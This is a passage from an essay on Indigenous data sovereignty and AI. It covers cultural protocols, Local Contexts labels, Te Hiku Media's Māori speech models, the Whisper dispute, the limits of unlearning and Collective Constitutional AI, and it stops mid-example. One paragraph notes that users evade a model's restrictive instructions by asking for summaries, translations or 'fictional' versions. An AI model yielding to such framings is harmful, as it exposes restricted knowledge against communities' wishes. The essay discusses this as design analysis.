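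Some protocols also depend on the season. Many Diné (Navajo) families tell Coyote stories only in winter. A chatbot can check the date, but January is midsummer for a Diné student in Sydney. The chatbot would also need to be told whether her family follows the season in the Diné homeland or in Sydney. The template in Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* links such rules to the land where the knowledge arose, which favours the homeland's season, though the family may judge otherwise.

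In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid speaking the name or showing the image of someone who has recently died. Australian broadcasters often put a warning before programmes for this reason. The period varies, and the family may shorten it or permit the name for a tribute. This rule is difficult to apply to a language model because the restriction starts when someone dies, which may be after training has finished. The model will then keep using a dead singer's name and describing her photographs unless someone informs it of her death. Permanently removing her name would make the model omit it long after her family has resumed speaking of her.

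### The Local Contexts labels

Local Contexts lets communities attach such rules to material that outsiders hold. Local Contexts (2023) counted 20 Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels and 10 Biocultural Labels. TK Labels are for material such as songs, stories and photographs, and Biocultural Labels are for biological collections and data, such as genetic samples. A community chooses a label in an online hub, rewrites the template text in its own words and often its own language, and applies it to a website, a dataset or an item in a collection. Local Contexts' *About the Labels* sorts the labels into three groups. The examples below come from a University of Oregon library guide, and the last column shows what information a user or an AI system would need to comply.

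| Group | Examples | What one must know to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Attribution, Clan, Family, Multiple Communities | Whose material it is |
| Protocol | Seasonal, Men General, Women Restricted, Secret / Sacred | Who is asking, when, and sometimes where |
| Permission | Non-Commercial, Outreach, Community Use Only | What the use is for, and whether the user belongs to the community |

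The best-known use of the labels is on recordings of the Passamaquoddy, one of the Wabanaki nations of Maine and eastern Canada. In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy speakers and singers on wax cylinders in Calais, Maine. Thirty-one cylinders survive, and the Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Atlas* calls them the oldest known surviving ethnographic field recordings. Harvard's Peabody Museum donated them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. The tribe learned of them only in the 1980s, and then discovered that the public had had access for years to sacred material, including a funeral ceremony.

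In 2014 the Passamaquoddy tribe began a project with Local Contexts and the Library of Congress's American Folklife Center to listen to the recordings again. Tribal members translated them and, according to the Library of Congress (2018), helped correct catalogue records that still carried early collectors' rudimentary descriptions. The tribe says in *Passamaquoddy Traditional Knowledge Labels* (Passamaquoddy Peoples' Knowledge Portal) that it is the authority over the recordings, whoever the "legal owners" may be.

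The Passamaquoddy tribe customised three labels. Elihtasik ("How it is done") is a request to credit the right person or the tribe. Ekehkimkewey ("Educational") marks material that the tribe has cleared for teaching. Ma yut monuwasiw ("This is not sold") rules out commercial use. All three appear in the Library of Congress' catalogue record for *Passamaquoddy numerals from 1 to 20*, a cylinder recording on which Noel Joseph counts to twenty, recites a counting-out rhyme and the days of the week, and performs a funeral song. The tribe consented to the Library putting this recording online, so a developer who filtered out everything catalogued as funeral music, meaning to be respectful, would overrule the tribe's decision.

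The labels have no legal force of their own. The Library describes them as educational and informational markers, which communities may use even for material in the public domain. It passes on the tribe's recommendations as a request, which depends on people reading the label and choosing to comply.

### How training separates a label from its material

The Passamaquoddy record shows how a web crawler and the later stages of training can make a label ineffective without anyone intending it. The label originates in the Local Contexts hub. *Understanding Legacy Traditional Knowledge Labels*, part of Mukurtu's guide to software for community archives, explains that a community can edit a label in the hub, which then sends the change to every linked page.

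1. A crawler copies the page as it stands on one day. The copy has no link to the hub, so the tribe's later changes never reach it.
2. A program extracts the text. It ignores the label's icon, because the icon is an image, and may discard the notice beside it as page furniture. On the Library's page the wording also stands in the catalogue entry, so there it may survive. The audio is a separate file, and a developer who collects and transcribes recordings may never take the catalogue entry at all.
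3. Other programs remove duplicates and cut long documents into passages. The Passamaquoddy numbers can end up in one passage and "This is not sold" in another. If a hobbyist has copied the numbers to a blog without the label, the developer may keep the blog's version and drop the Library's.
4. Even where label and numbers have stayed together, the model learns the label in training as one more sentence to predict. It might later quote the label correctly to one user and write an advertising jingle with the numbers for another.

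People in this sequence can break the protocol without meaning to. The crawler's operator may never have heard of it, and the developer receives the text without a label and assumes it is ordinary.

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has issued a *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (IEEE 2890-2025), which covers how to record where such data came from and what has happened to them since. IEEE (2025) lists it as an active standard, approved by the board on 10 September 2025 and published on 14 November. According to IEEE's abstract, it sets out how to embed this record digitally so that it can travel with the data and connect them to people and place. Local Contexts labels also carry provenance, but IEEE 2890 adds a common set of parameters that engineers can build into data systems, including for material no community has labelled yet.

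The standard's term "data actors" covers devices and applications as well as people and organisations. The University of Arizona reports that the standard makes the humans in charge responsible for what the machines do with the data. If a developer followed it, the provenance record would survive the second and third steps above, and the developer could tell the Passamaquoddy which of their recordings had gone into a model. The record would still not carry over into the weights at the fourth step. IEEE 2890 is also voluntary, and a record of where data came from does not by itself grant or refuse permission to use it. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, calls provenance a first step towards Indigenous governance of the data.

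### Three ways a system could honour a protocol

Leaving protected material out of training is the strongest protection for knowledge that no outsider should have, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned. But a developer first has to find the material, and most of it has no label. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) built a program that detects Indigenous knowledge in academic papers and sorts it into nine domains, which they defined with Inuit partners. It could help a developer flag passages for a community to review. However, detecting Inuit knowledge in a passage does not show whether Inuit want it left out, and someone who wanted to harvest such passages could use the same list.

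Removal also cannot accommodate restrictions that apply only in a certain season or during a period of mourning, since the developer would have to retrain the model each time the rule changed. If the developer removes everything about a people, including open material, the model will have learned about them only from passing mentions. When a user asks for a sacred story, it may then invent one, which would misrepresent the people even though it reveals no secret.

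Another possibility is to keep the material in a database outside the weights and have the system check each user's permissions before passing on only what that user may see. This suits conditional rules best, because an archivist can open a winter story in December, close it in spring and withdraw a photograph on the day of a death, all with immediate effect. Software can already represent some of these rules. The *Traditional Knowledge Label ontology*, a formal vocabulary for computers, classes six TK Labels as access rules, including those for men's and women's restricted material.

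Access control depends on someone telling the software who the user is. In a community's own archive, staff who know the families can assign permissions, but a public chatbot has no such staff. Access control also does not remove copies already in a model's weights, and an authorised user can paste restricted material into another chatbot, whose developer may then train on it.

The easiest method is to instruct the model to decline or to refer the user to the community. It is the only one of the three that helps with material a model has already learned. Referral is often better than declining. Camille Callison, who chaired the IEEE group's Indigenous caucus, says the aim of provenance is to direct people back to the communities who own the knowledge, so that they can work with those communities. A user who asks for a restricted story could learn which people it belongs to and where their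 cultural office publishes material for the public.

Such instructions can fail to protect restricted material, and they can also block material that a community wants to share. A user can get round them by asking for a summary, a translation or a "fictional" version. If an instruction lists every restricted story by name, the model reveals the list if it repeats the instruction. A vague instruction ("be careful with Indigenous topics") may lead the model to refuse to share the Passamaquoddy numbers, which the tribe wants schools to teach. Referring users to a community can also overburden it. If a chatbot with a billion users sends even a tiny fraction of them to a tribal office with two employees, the staff will spend their days answering strangers. A developer should therefore ask a community before naming it as a point of contact, and pay for the work.

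Each method covers something the others miss, so a developer would do best to combine them. That means excluding secret and sacred material as far as communities are willing to identify it, keeping conditional material in community-run archives, and using instructions for whatever has already got through.

### Can a system follow the rule if it cannot tell who is asking?

According to one argument, a public chatbot cannot follow a protocol that allows only initiated women to hear a story, because it cannot verify who is initiated. It has the user's words and perhaps her account name and location, none of which proves initiation. That leaves three options: telling everyone the story, which breaks the protocol; telling anyone who claims to qualify, which breaks it whenever someone lies; or refusing everyone, which turns away the women entitled to hear it.

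The case for a chatbot refusing everyone is convincing where the teachers are alive. A protocol that entitles a woman to a story normally entitles her to learn it from the right person, such as an aunt or an elder, so she loses nothing if a chatbot withholds it. The case is weaker where the machine's copy is one of the few left. According to the Maine Secretary of State's atlas, only about 12 percent of Passamaquoddy tribal members are fluent in the language, and the tribe has had to recover songs from the cylinders. If a people depends on recordings to relearn its own songs, a system that refuses everyone also withholds the songs from the people who inherit them.

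Another objection is that a book has no way of identifying its reader, yet few people conclude that nobody should print books. Milne and Kaa, in *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence*, recall that Māori took up literacy eagerly in the nineteenth century and used it to carry formal speech far beyond the marae. But Kaa stresses that the ancestors chose what to take up and what to leave alone, and a people whose archive a crawler has copied made no such choice. A library can also move a book to a restricted shelf when a family complains, while a developer cannot easily remove a story from a model's weights. Still, the problem is older than AI. Anthropologists printed restricted knowledge for a century, and much of the restricted knowledge in a model comes from their books.

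The strongest objection is that identifying people is an ordinary task. Banks do it routinely, and a tribal archive could give its members logins and let elders decide who belongs to which group. This is right, so a chatbot that a people runs for its own members could follow a rule that depends on who is asking. It would apply the judgement of people with authority rather than judge anyone's standing itself. The argument still holds for a chatbot open to anonymous users. Its developer could not fix the problem by asking the women about their initiation, because the company would then hold a register of who has been initiated, which the protocol may also forbid.

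Some protocols apply no matter who is listening. For example, any chatbot could credit the Passamaquoddy when it uses their numbers, as long as its developer kept the attribution.

### Taiuru's framework and Mead's tests

Taiuru has also proposed an AI framework for Indigenous peoples to judge whole systems, called He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi (roughly "a person, a puppet, a shadow"). *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), an article that the Māori news service Waatea News produced with AI, describes it as a way for Māori communities to evaluate whether an AI system aligns with tikanga and upholds Māori data sovereignty. The evaluation covers how the system's makers collect, store and use information, and whether Māori keep authority over knowledge that comes from their communities.

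A tribe's language app would do well on these points if speakers had donated the recordings and the tribe kept them on its own server. A commercial chatbot would do badly, or its developer would be unable to say where the Māori text came from, which would also count against it. The tribe's app could still break a protocol, for instance by playing one family's lament to every learner, so a community would also have to judge particular uses.

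For such doubtful cases, Taiuru's 2025 policy points to five tests by the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead. For the lament, a community would ask whether playing it breaches the tapu of the dead, and whether using it as a vocabulary exercise damages its mauri. It would then ask whether there is a wrong to put right, and what the app's makers would have to do to restore the balance. It would also look for precedents, such as what elders decided when a radio station played a similar song, and consider principles such as kinship and care for others. People reach a position by discussing the case, and two tribes may reach different ones.

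This takes time and knowledgeable people, which many organisations have not provided. Taiuru questioned 39 New Zealand government bodies and found that 28 assigned no staff time to Māori data. Taiuru also argues that researchers often lead the common Māori data frameworks, including Te Mana Raraunga's, without enough accountability to communities. The same standard of accountability applies to *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, which has authority in a tribe only if that tribe decides to adopt it.

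## Authority over models trained on Indigenous data

A tribe that assesses a commercial chatbot using Taiuru's framework may conclude that the developer should never have used the tribe's stories. It is less obvious what the tribe can then demand, because the developer designed the model, paid for the training and holds the weights. Many Indigenous technologists argue that a people's authority over its data also covers the models that others build from that data.

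### The argument from data to models

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A people has authority over its data, including what later holders do with them.
2. A model trained on the data carries something of them. It can reproduce parts of them, or it has abilities and earns money that it would not have without them.
3. Authority over data extends to whatever someone makes from them, as far as the product still depends on them.
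4. Therefore, the people has authority over the model and its outputs, to that extent.

Advocates seldom state the third premise, that authority over data carries over to a model trained on it, but the argument fails without it. Authority over a material does not always carry over to the product. A farmer who sells wheat has no say over the bread. But a translator needs the novelist's permission to publish a translation, even though the translator chose every word of it. A reader who learns something about style from the novel needs no permission. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model is more like the translation or the reader.

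One reply to the argument is that the text was public, so the developer took nothing that anyone was guarding. Ruckstuhl, writing in a New York University law journal, compares this attitude to *terra nullius*, the colonial fiction that Indigenous land belonged to no one, and calls its modern counterpart *datum nullius*. Hill reports that Amber Craig made a similar case in a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026. Craig traced a line from the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands their explorers reached, through the 1840s surveys of Māori land and families, to today's AI systems. Her argument is mainly economic. She says Māori hand over data, and offshore companies gain the value and sell it back to Māori as answers about their own knowledge and genealogy.

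The comparison with land is imperfect, because a family that lost its land could no longer farm it, whereas a crawler leaves the archive intact. But a family whose story is copied loses its say over who hears it, and perhaps its place as the source people consult. The reply that the text was public also leaves out who published it. If an ethnographer put a lament in a book, the people it came from never decided to release it. The reply is much stronger for a tribe's own press releases, which the tribe wrote for anyone to read. Even then, a tribe that published a web page in 2005 agreed to let people read it and could hardly have had a language model in mind.

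A developer may also reply that a model holds patterns, not records. This is largely true, though models can reproduce passages that appear often in their training data. The harder cases involve no copying. If a company builds a synthetic voice from a woman's recordings, the finished voice may contain none of them, yet her family would recognise it at once, even in sentences she never spoke. It would be odd to tell them that nothing of hers is in it. By contrast, a model that has learned to end sentences with a full stop from Māori web pages and a billion others carries nothing identifiably Māori. The second premise is therefore much truer of some models than of others, and the people's authority should vary accordingly.

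A source that makes up a tiny share of a model's training data can still provide almost all of one ability. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, of which 1,381 hours, or 0.2 percent, were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. If OpenAI trained Whisper again without those hours, the model's English would hardly change, but its Māori would probably be close to useless. This dependence supports giving Māori a say over whether and how Whisper handles te reo, despite their tiny share of the data, but not a veto over how it handles Portuguese.

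The last reply is that no culture has an exclusive claim to its ideas. Many peoples believe in caring for guests or closing a fishing ground after a drowning, and no one should need a licence to recommend either. This is right, so the argument has to be about particular recordings, texts, names, designs and restricted knowledge. Language is a borderline case. New Zealand law recognises te reo as a taonga of the Māori people, yet anyone may learn it, and Māori organisations encourage this. Their complaint is about who records the speakers and who profits from the tools.

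Māori disagree among themselves on that point. Taiuru argues that Māori are perhaps the worst offenders in commercialising te reo, citing dictionaries that users must pay for and new phone and printer terms that their creators do not share. He adds that nobody objects until a Māori-owned business is under threat. This disagreement makes it harder for any one Māori organisation to grant or refuse permission on behalf of all te reo speakers, but it does not give an outside company any right to the language.

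### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

Paul Brown of the University of Waikato and his colleagues proposed a broader claim in 2023 and argued for it in a journal article, *Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2024). Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) states in brief that an algorithmic system should be subject to Māori rules, laws and governance if it uses Māori data, or if it is applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights or interests. It keeps the six headings of Te Mana Raraunga's principles, with rewritten text under them.

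Algorithmic sovereignty goes further than data sovereignty. A ministry in Wellington might buy a foreign system that predicts which families need a visit from child protection staff, and that the vendor trained without any Māori records. Data sovereignty gives Māori a say over the family records the ministry feeds into the system, but not over what the vendor chose to predict or how a social worker reads the score. Under algorithmic sovereignty, Māori have a right to control the motives behind a system, its design, its choice of inputs and the interpretation of its outputs. The developer would have to build in a way for Māori families to challenge their scores. Māori would also decide which outputs, as well as which inputs, are tapu.

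This claim rests on self-determination and on the right to take part in decisions that affect one's people. It does not depend on Māori having supplied the training material, so it would hold even if the argument that authority over data extends to models trained on it failed.

The consent rule is the most demanding part. It requires free, prior and informed consent from a Māori community to both the development and the use of any algorithm applied to that community. A vendor cannot obtain prior consent to develop a product it has already finished. Developers of general-purpose chatbots face a further problem because they do not know in advance which communities will be affected. Tikanga in Technology's definition covers outputs that people use "for decision-making or support", which includes a hospital nurse's question about a Māori patient and probably excludes a teenager's request for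 a poem. A workable reading would make the hospital responsible for getting consent, since it knows whom it treats, and require the developer to disclose what the hospital and the community need to know.

Many systems are already in use without such consent. *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems* (Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie, 2025) notes that many of the algorithms running in New Zealand's public sector use Māori data.

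### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

The fullest example of a people exercising authority over models is Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It went on air in 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi. Its history of itself, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes an early programme that interviewed elders who were native speakers, mainly so that listeners could hear the language of the region. Staff also took tape recorders, and later cameras, to community meetings. On 30 May 2013, elders and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae and passed two resolutions that led the station into digital innovation. The station put its content on its own online platform in 2014, partly because 84 percent of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North.

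Te Hiku then digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was very slow. In 2018 it won public funding to teach computers te reo. Recordings of elders were not enough, because the software also had to recognise speech from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. Te Hiku therefore ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), in which volunteers read phrases aloud. According to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, the chip company whose software Te Hiku uses, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days. They read over 200,000 phrases and supplied more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

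Azin and colleagues write that Te Hiku rejected corporate offers to buy its recordings, and Taiuru's account of the controversy names the translation company Lionbridge. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, describes the position behind the refusal, which is that any project that uses Māori data must directly benefit Māori, and Māori must carry it out. A sale would have paid for more transcription in the short term, but it would also have let a much larger company release the first Māori speech products on its own terms.

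Te Hiku has changed the purpose of its recordings, which raises a similar question of consent to the Havasupai case. An elder who gave a radio interview in 1995 could not have agreed to its use in training speech recognition software, and many of those elders have since died. The cases differ in who approved the change. At Te Hiku, the elders' meeting set the direction, the station answers to the five iwi, and staff who know the speakers' families decide what enters a training set. This is a good way to get collective approval, but it does not show that each speaker would have agreed.

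### The speech tools and who decides when they are ready

Te Hiku built an automatic transcription service called Kaituhi with the technology firm Dragonfly Data Science, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku also made a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. In 2019 the government awarded it 13 million New Zealand dollars for Papa Reo, a seven-year project to build language tools, starting with te reo (figure from Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*). The long-term aim is for smaller Indigenous communities to create their own speech tools on the same platform.

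The usual measure of a transcription model is its word error rate. One counts the words that the model substituted (S), left out (D) or wrongly inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in a correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent as the model developed. They trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of speech and a later one on about 5,000. The current model handles both Māori and New Zealand English and has 120 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion for the large versions of Whisper.

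Te Hiku measured this on its own benchmark because it found the standard one, FLEURS, unsuitable. FLEURS has four Māori speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, reading translated Wikipedia sentences. One translation describes heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. As Te Hiku's model improved on the speech of elders born before 1930, it got worse on FLEURS, so an outside developer who relied on FLEURS would have rejected the better model. Te Hiku does not publish its benchmark, to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders cannot check the 10 percent figure without asking to work with it.

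*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how language specialists used their authority over the model to hold back a new version, even though it had a lower error rate. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though everyone spells it with *wh*. The new version began to spell such words as they sounded, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of the volunteers' recordings, which include many regional accents, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. This fixed the fault and further reduced the error rate. A company that served a hundred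 languages would probably have released the faulty version, since its overall score had improved.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku shares its data and tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and manages them under tikanga (Māori custom). Any use must respect the mana (authority and dignity) of the people the recordings came from, and benefits go back to the source.

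The licence has several versions. Papa Reo's *Kaitiakitanga License* governs the interface through which other programs can use Te Hiku's speech tools. It expressly protects both the data and models derived from it, which puts the third premise of the argument into a contract. Te Hiku may grant access to applicants whose intentions align with tikanga. The terms forbid surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori corpora. Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts through the interface and train a rival model on the transcripts, all without using Te Hiku's recordings. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for Kaituhi, whoever uploads a recording for transcription remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

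Supporters of open source software object that these terms keep useful tools from people who could build on them, including Māori programmers with no connection to Te Hiku. Papa Reo answers in the licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, because colonisation held back their ability to develop. If everyone may use the data, those with the most computers will gain most. This is plausible for large companies, but a Māori student with a laptop would also gain from open access, so the licence is fair only if Te Hiku readily grants such people permission. The licence's test of intentions is also vague, and Te Hiku both applies the test and can revise the terms of what it calls a living licence. A more serious limit is that the licence binds only those who accept it.

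### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI accepted no such licence. It released Whisper on 21 September 2022 as open source software that anyone could download. Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release on behalf of Papa Reo in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. The programmer Willison (2023) picked out their main questions: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make a derived work and release it.

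The last question matters most for models. Even if a broadcaster had lawfully put its programmes online, that alone would not entitle it to license a speech model on behalf of all Māori. Whisper's defenders can point out that free transcription helps a small language. The Indigenous experts in Chandran's report agreed that such technology can help preserve and revive languages, but they objected to harvesting data without consent. A tool can be useful even if its maker had no right to the material, and its usefulness is a reason to negotiate.

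In June 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported Māori experts' warning that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported a new partnership that aims to put tikanga at the heart of AI. Counting from the 2019 award, Papa Reo's seven years of funding end this year. New Zealand's business and innovation ministry, MBIE, lists a project in which Te Hiku will use its transcription tools to bring Māori and scientific knowledge together in climate research.

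### Withdrawing consent after training

Suppose OpenAI agreed that it should not have used the Māori recordings. It could delete the audio files in an afternoon, but the model would be unchanged. The reason is in how training works. At each step the computer takes the current weights *w* and a batch of examples *x*, calculates the direction *g* in which a change of weights would increase the error, and moves a small distance *η* the other way:

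new *w* = *w* − *η* · *g*(*w*, *x*)

Because *g* depends on the current weights, every training step after a batch of Māori recordings differs slightly from what it would have been without them. Even if the developer had kept a record of the steps that used those recordings and subtracted those steps, the recordings' influence on all the later steps would remain.

The remedies differ in how much they undo.

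| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the data | A model that never had the material | The cost of a new training run, and copies of the old model |
| "Unlearning", or further training to suppress the material | A model that is less likely to reproduce it, at lower cost | Possible traces in the weights, which later training may revive |
| Block certain outputs | An immediate stop in the developer's own service | Unchanged weights, and a block that others can remove from their copies |
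| Delete the data from training collections | Protection from future models that draw on those collections | Models that already exist |
| Pay the people or give it a say over later versions | Some return of value and control | The fact that the people had not agreed |

An exchange on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, shows how few of these options are open to anyone but the developer. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user, mmitchell, proposed that Whisper's publishers work with Māori on how people may use their data, then retrain the model without te reo. Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could retrain it, because only OpenAI had the training data, and suggested a block instead. Whisper begins each transcript by predicting the language of the audio. A programmer can set the probability of "Māori" to zero so that the model never selects it as the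 language for a transcript. This takes a few lines of code, but it affects only the copy on which someone runs them. It would also take the tool away from Māori speakers, the people with the best claim to it. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that his side wanted to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, but did not want access to them.

Requests to delete data from collections have had some success. Azin and colleagues mention that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from its site. Regulators can also order companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. But a model trained on one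 company's photographs is much easier to give up than one trained on a large part of the web, and no regulator can recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

Consent to training is therefore close to irrevocable, and a developer who asks for it should say so. A people told only that it may withdraw "at any time" has not given informed consent. It is better to keep the people's contribution separable from the start by training a small add-on set of weights on the recordings, leaving the main model unchanged, and letting the people hold the add-on. If the people withdraws, the developer removes the add-on. Craig's plans for Papawai Marae, in the Wairarapa region, follow a similar logic. She wants to bring back data that others have taken about the area's land and water, and host it on the community's own land.

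### Finding out which data are covered

A people has to know that someone holds its data before it can ask about the data, refuse its use or withdraw it. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) argues that New Zealand's universities cannot meet this condition because they have no internal means of tracking Māori research data, and so do not know what they hold or how much. The paper reviews the literature and proposes a framework, but it does not audit any university's servers. Its reasoning is still persuasive. Nobody can apply Māori rules to a dataset that no catalogue identifies as Māori, so the university's ordinary rules apply by default.

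Brown and colleagues want universities to record the origin of Māori research data and the conditions on their use, under Māori governance and in lasting relationships with communities. Their definition includes data about resources and environments as well as people, so a chemist's measurements of a river may qualify even if the file doesn't contain the word "Māori" and a keyword search would miss them.

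Azin and colleagues tested how much a computer can find in published text by running their program, IKTRACE, on 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. The program used three methods. The first picked out names of communities, knowledge holders, organisations and places. The second converted each sentence into a list of numbers and compared it with the average list for a set of typical terms in each of 11 categories. It kept sentences with a similarity score above 0.5, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The third used a language model to fill in a form with ten fields, such as "Indigenous group" and "conservation strategy".

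The first method found more than 100,000 names. An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 percent. The second method found over 6,500 matches, and three experts reviewed 105 of them. The acceptance rate measures only how often the program's flags were correct. A program that found 100 relevant passages and missed 900 could score just as well. The missed passages matter most to a people that wants its knowledge left out of a model. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers had chosen documents they knew to be relevant, while most of a web crawl is about other things.

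A developer who used such a program to find out whom to ask would need to keep the acknowledgements, because that is where scientists often thank the communities and elders who taught them, sometimes naming them nowhere else. The researchers removed the acknowledgements to reduce noise, which was sensible because they were looking for knowledge in the main text.

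## Indigenous peoples in deliberation about AI values

A developer can use the acknowledgements of a scientific paper to find out which community to ask about a text. Knowing whom to ask about a model's rules is harder, because those rules affect everyone who uses the model. Since 2023, some developers have asked the public, usually by inviting a sample of individuals to discuss or vote on how a model should behave. Indigenous people may be in the sample, but they take part as members of the public, and nobody asks their peoples for consent.

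### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

The best-known deliberation about AI values is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. It was one of the organisation's Alignment Assemblies, a series of experiments in collective input begun earlier that year (Collective Intelligence Project, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). Anthropic's employees had written Claude's existing constitution. For this project, the team wrote a different one from public input and trained a research model on it (Huang, Liao and colleagues 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

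1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because some participants in the pilots had sent in gibberish.
2. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. The participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
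3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. The team then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with it:

   score(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement in the example would just have missed it. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A grader model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the team trained the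 research model on these judgements. It trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well as the other in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research, so the exercise had some effect on a product. It is less clear how much any one principle affects a model. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle.

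Nobody knows how many Native Americans took part. The survey company's tools did not let the organisers select participants by race. They also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly because they did not want to claim that the results represented any group. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, lists other ways of recruiting that the team considered, such as starting from associations like Black in AI. The team chose a representative sample as a reasonable and manageable first step.

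The resulting constitution contains little that would help an Indigenous people. The organisers' opening statements included one that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives and another that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but neither is among the 75 principles. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while the public's version has one about accepting people of different races, religions and backgrounds. Participants also voted on whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights and whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two opinion groups disagreed about both statements, so the team dropped them. Much of the debate over Indigenous data is about when a collective's authority should prevail over an individual's wishes, and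 a method that keeps only what both groups accept cannot settle that question.

The moderators' criteria would probably have excluded the central demand of Indigenous data sovereignty. The moderators removed statements that a change to the constitution could not put into effect, such as that the AI should be up to date with current events. If a participant had written, "The AI should not be trained on a tribe's stories unless the tribe agrees," a moderator applying the criteria consistently would have had to remove the statement, because a model learns from the stories before it learns from a constitution.

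### Thirty people for 575 tribes

Suppose a future exercise did record race, and drew 1,000 adults in exact proportion to the population. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people, or 2.9 percent of the US population, identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. About 3.7 million, or 1.1 percent, gave no other race. The sample would include about 30 Native people by the broader count and 11 by the narrower one. The United States has had 575 federally recognised tribes since December 2025, when the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina gained full recognition. Even if each of the 30 belonged to a different tribe, 545 tribes would have nobody in the sample. Some of the 30 might not be citizens of any tribe, since the census records how people identify themselves.

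Thirty people are also too few to show what Native Americans in general think. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people agrees with a statement, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *n* = 30 and *p* = 0.5, this comes to 18 percentage points. If half of the 30 agreed, the true figure among all Native Americans could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. The estimate would be even less precise on Polis, because participants vote on only some of the statements. In the 2023 exercise, participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, and 275 statements remained after moderation, so only about four of the 30 would have voted on a typical statement.

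In a hypothetical example, all 1,000 people vote on the statement "The AI should answer every question about religion as fully as it can." All 30 Native participants reject it because some of their ceremonies are not for outsiders. The other 970 accept it, giving it 97 percent support.

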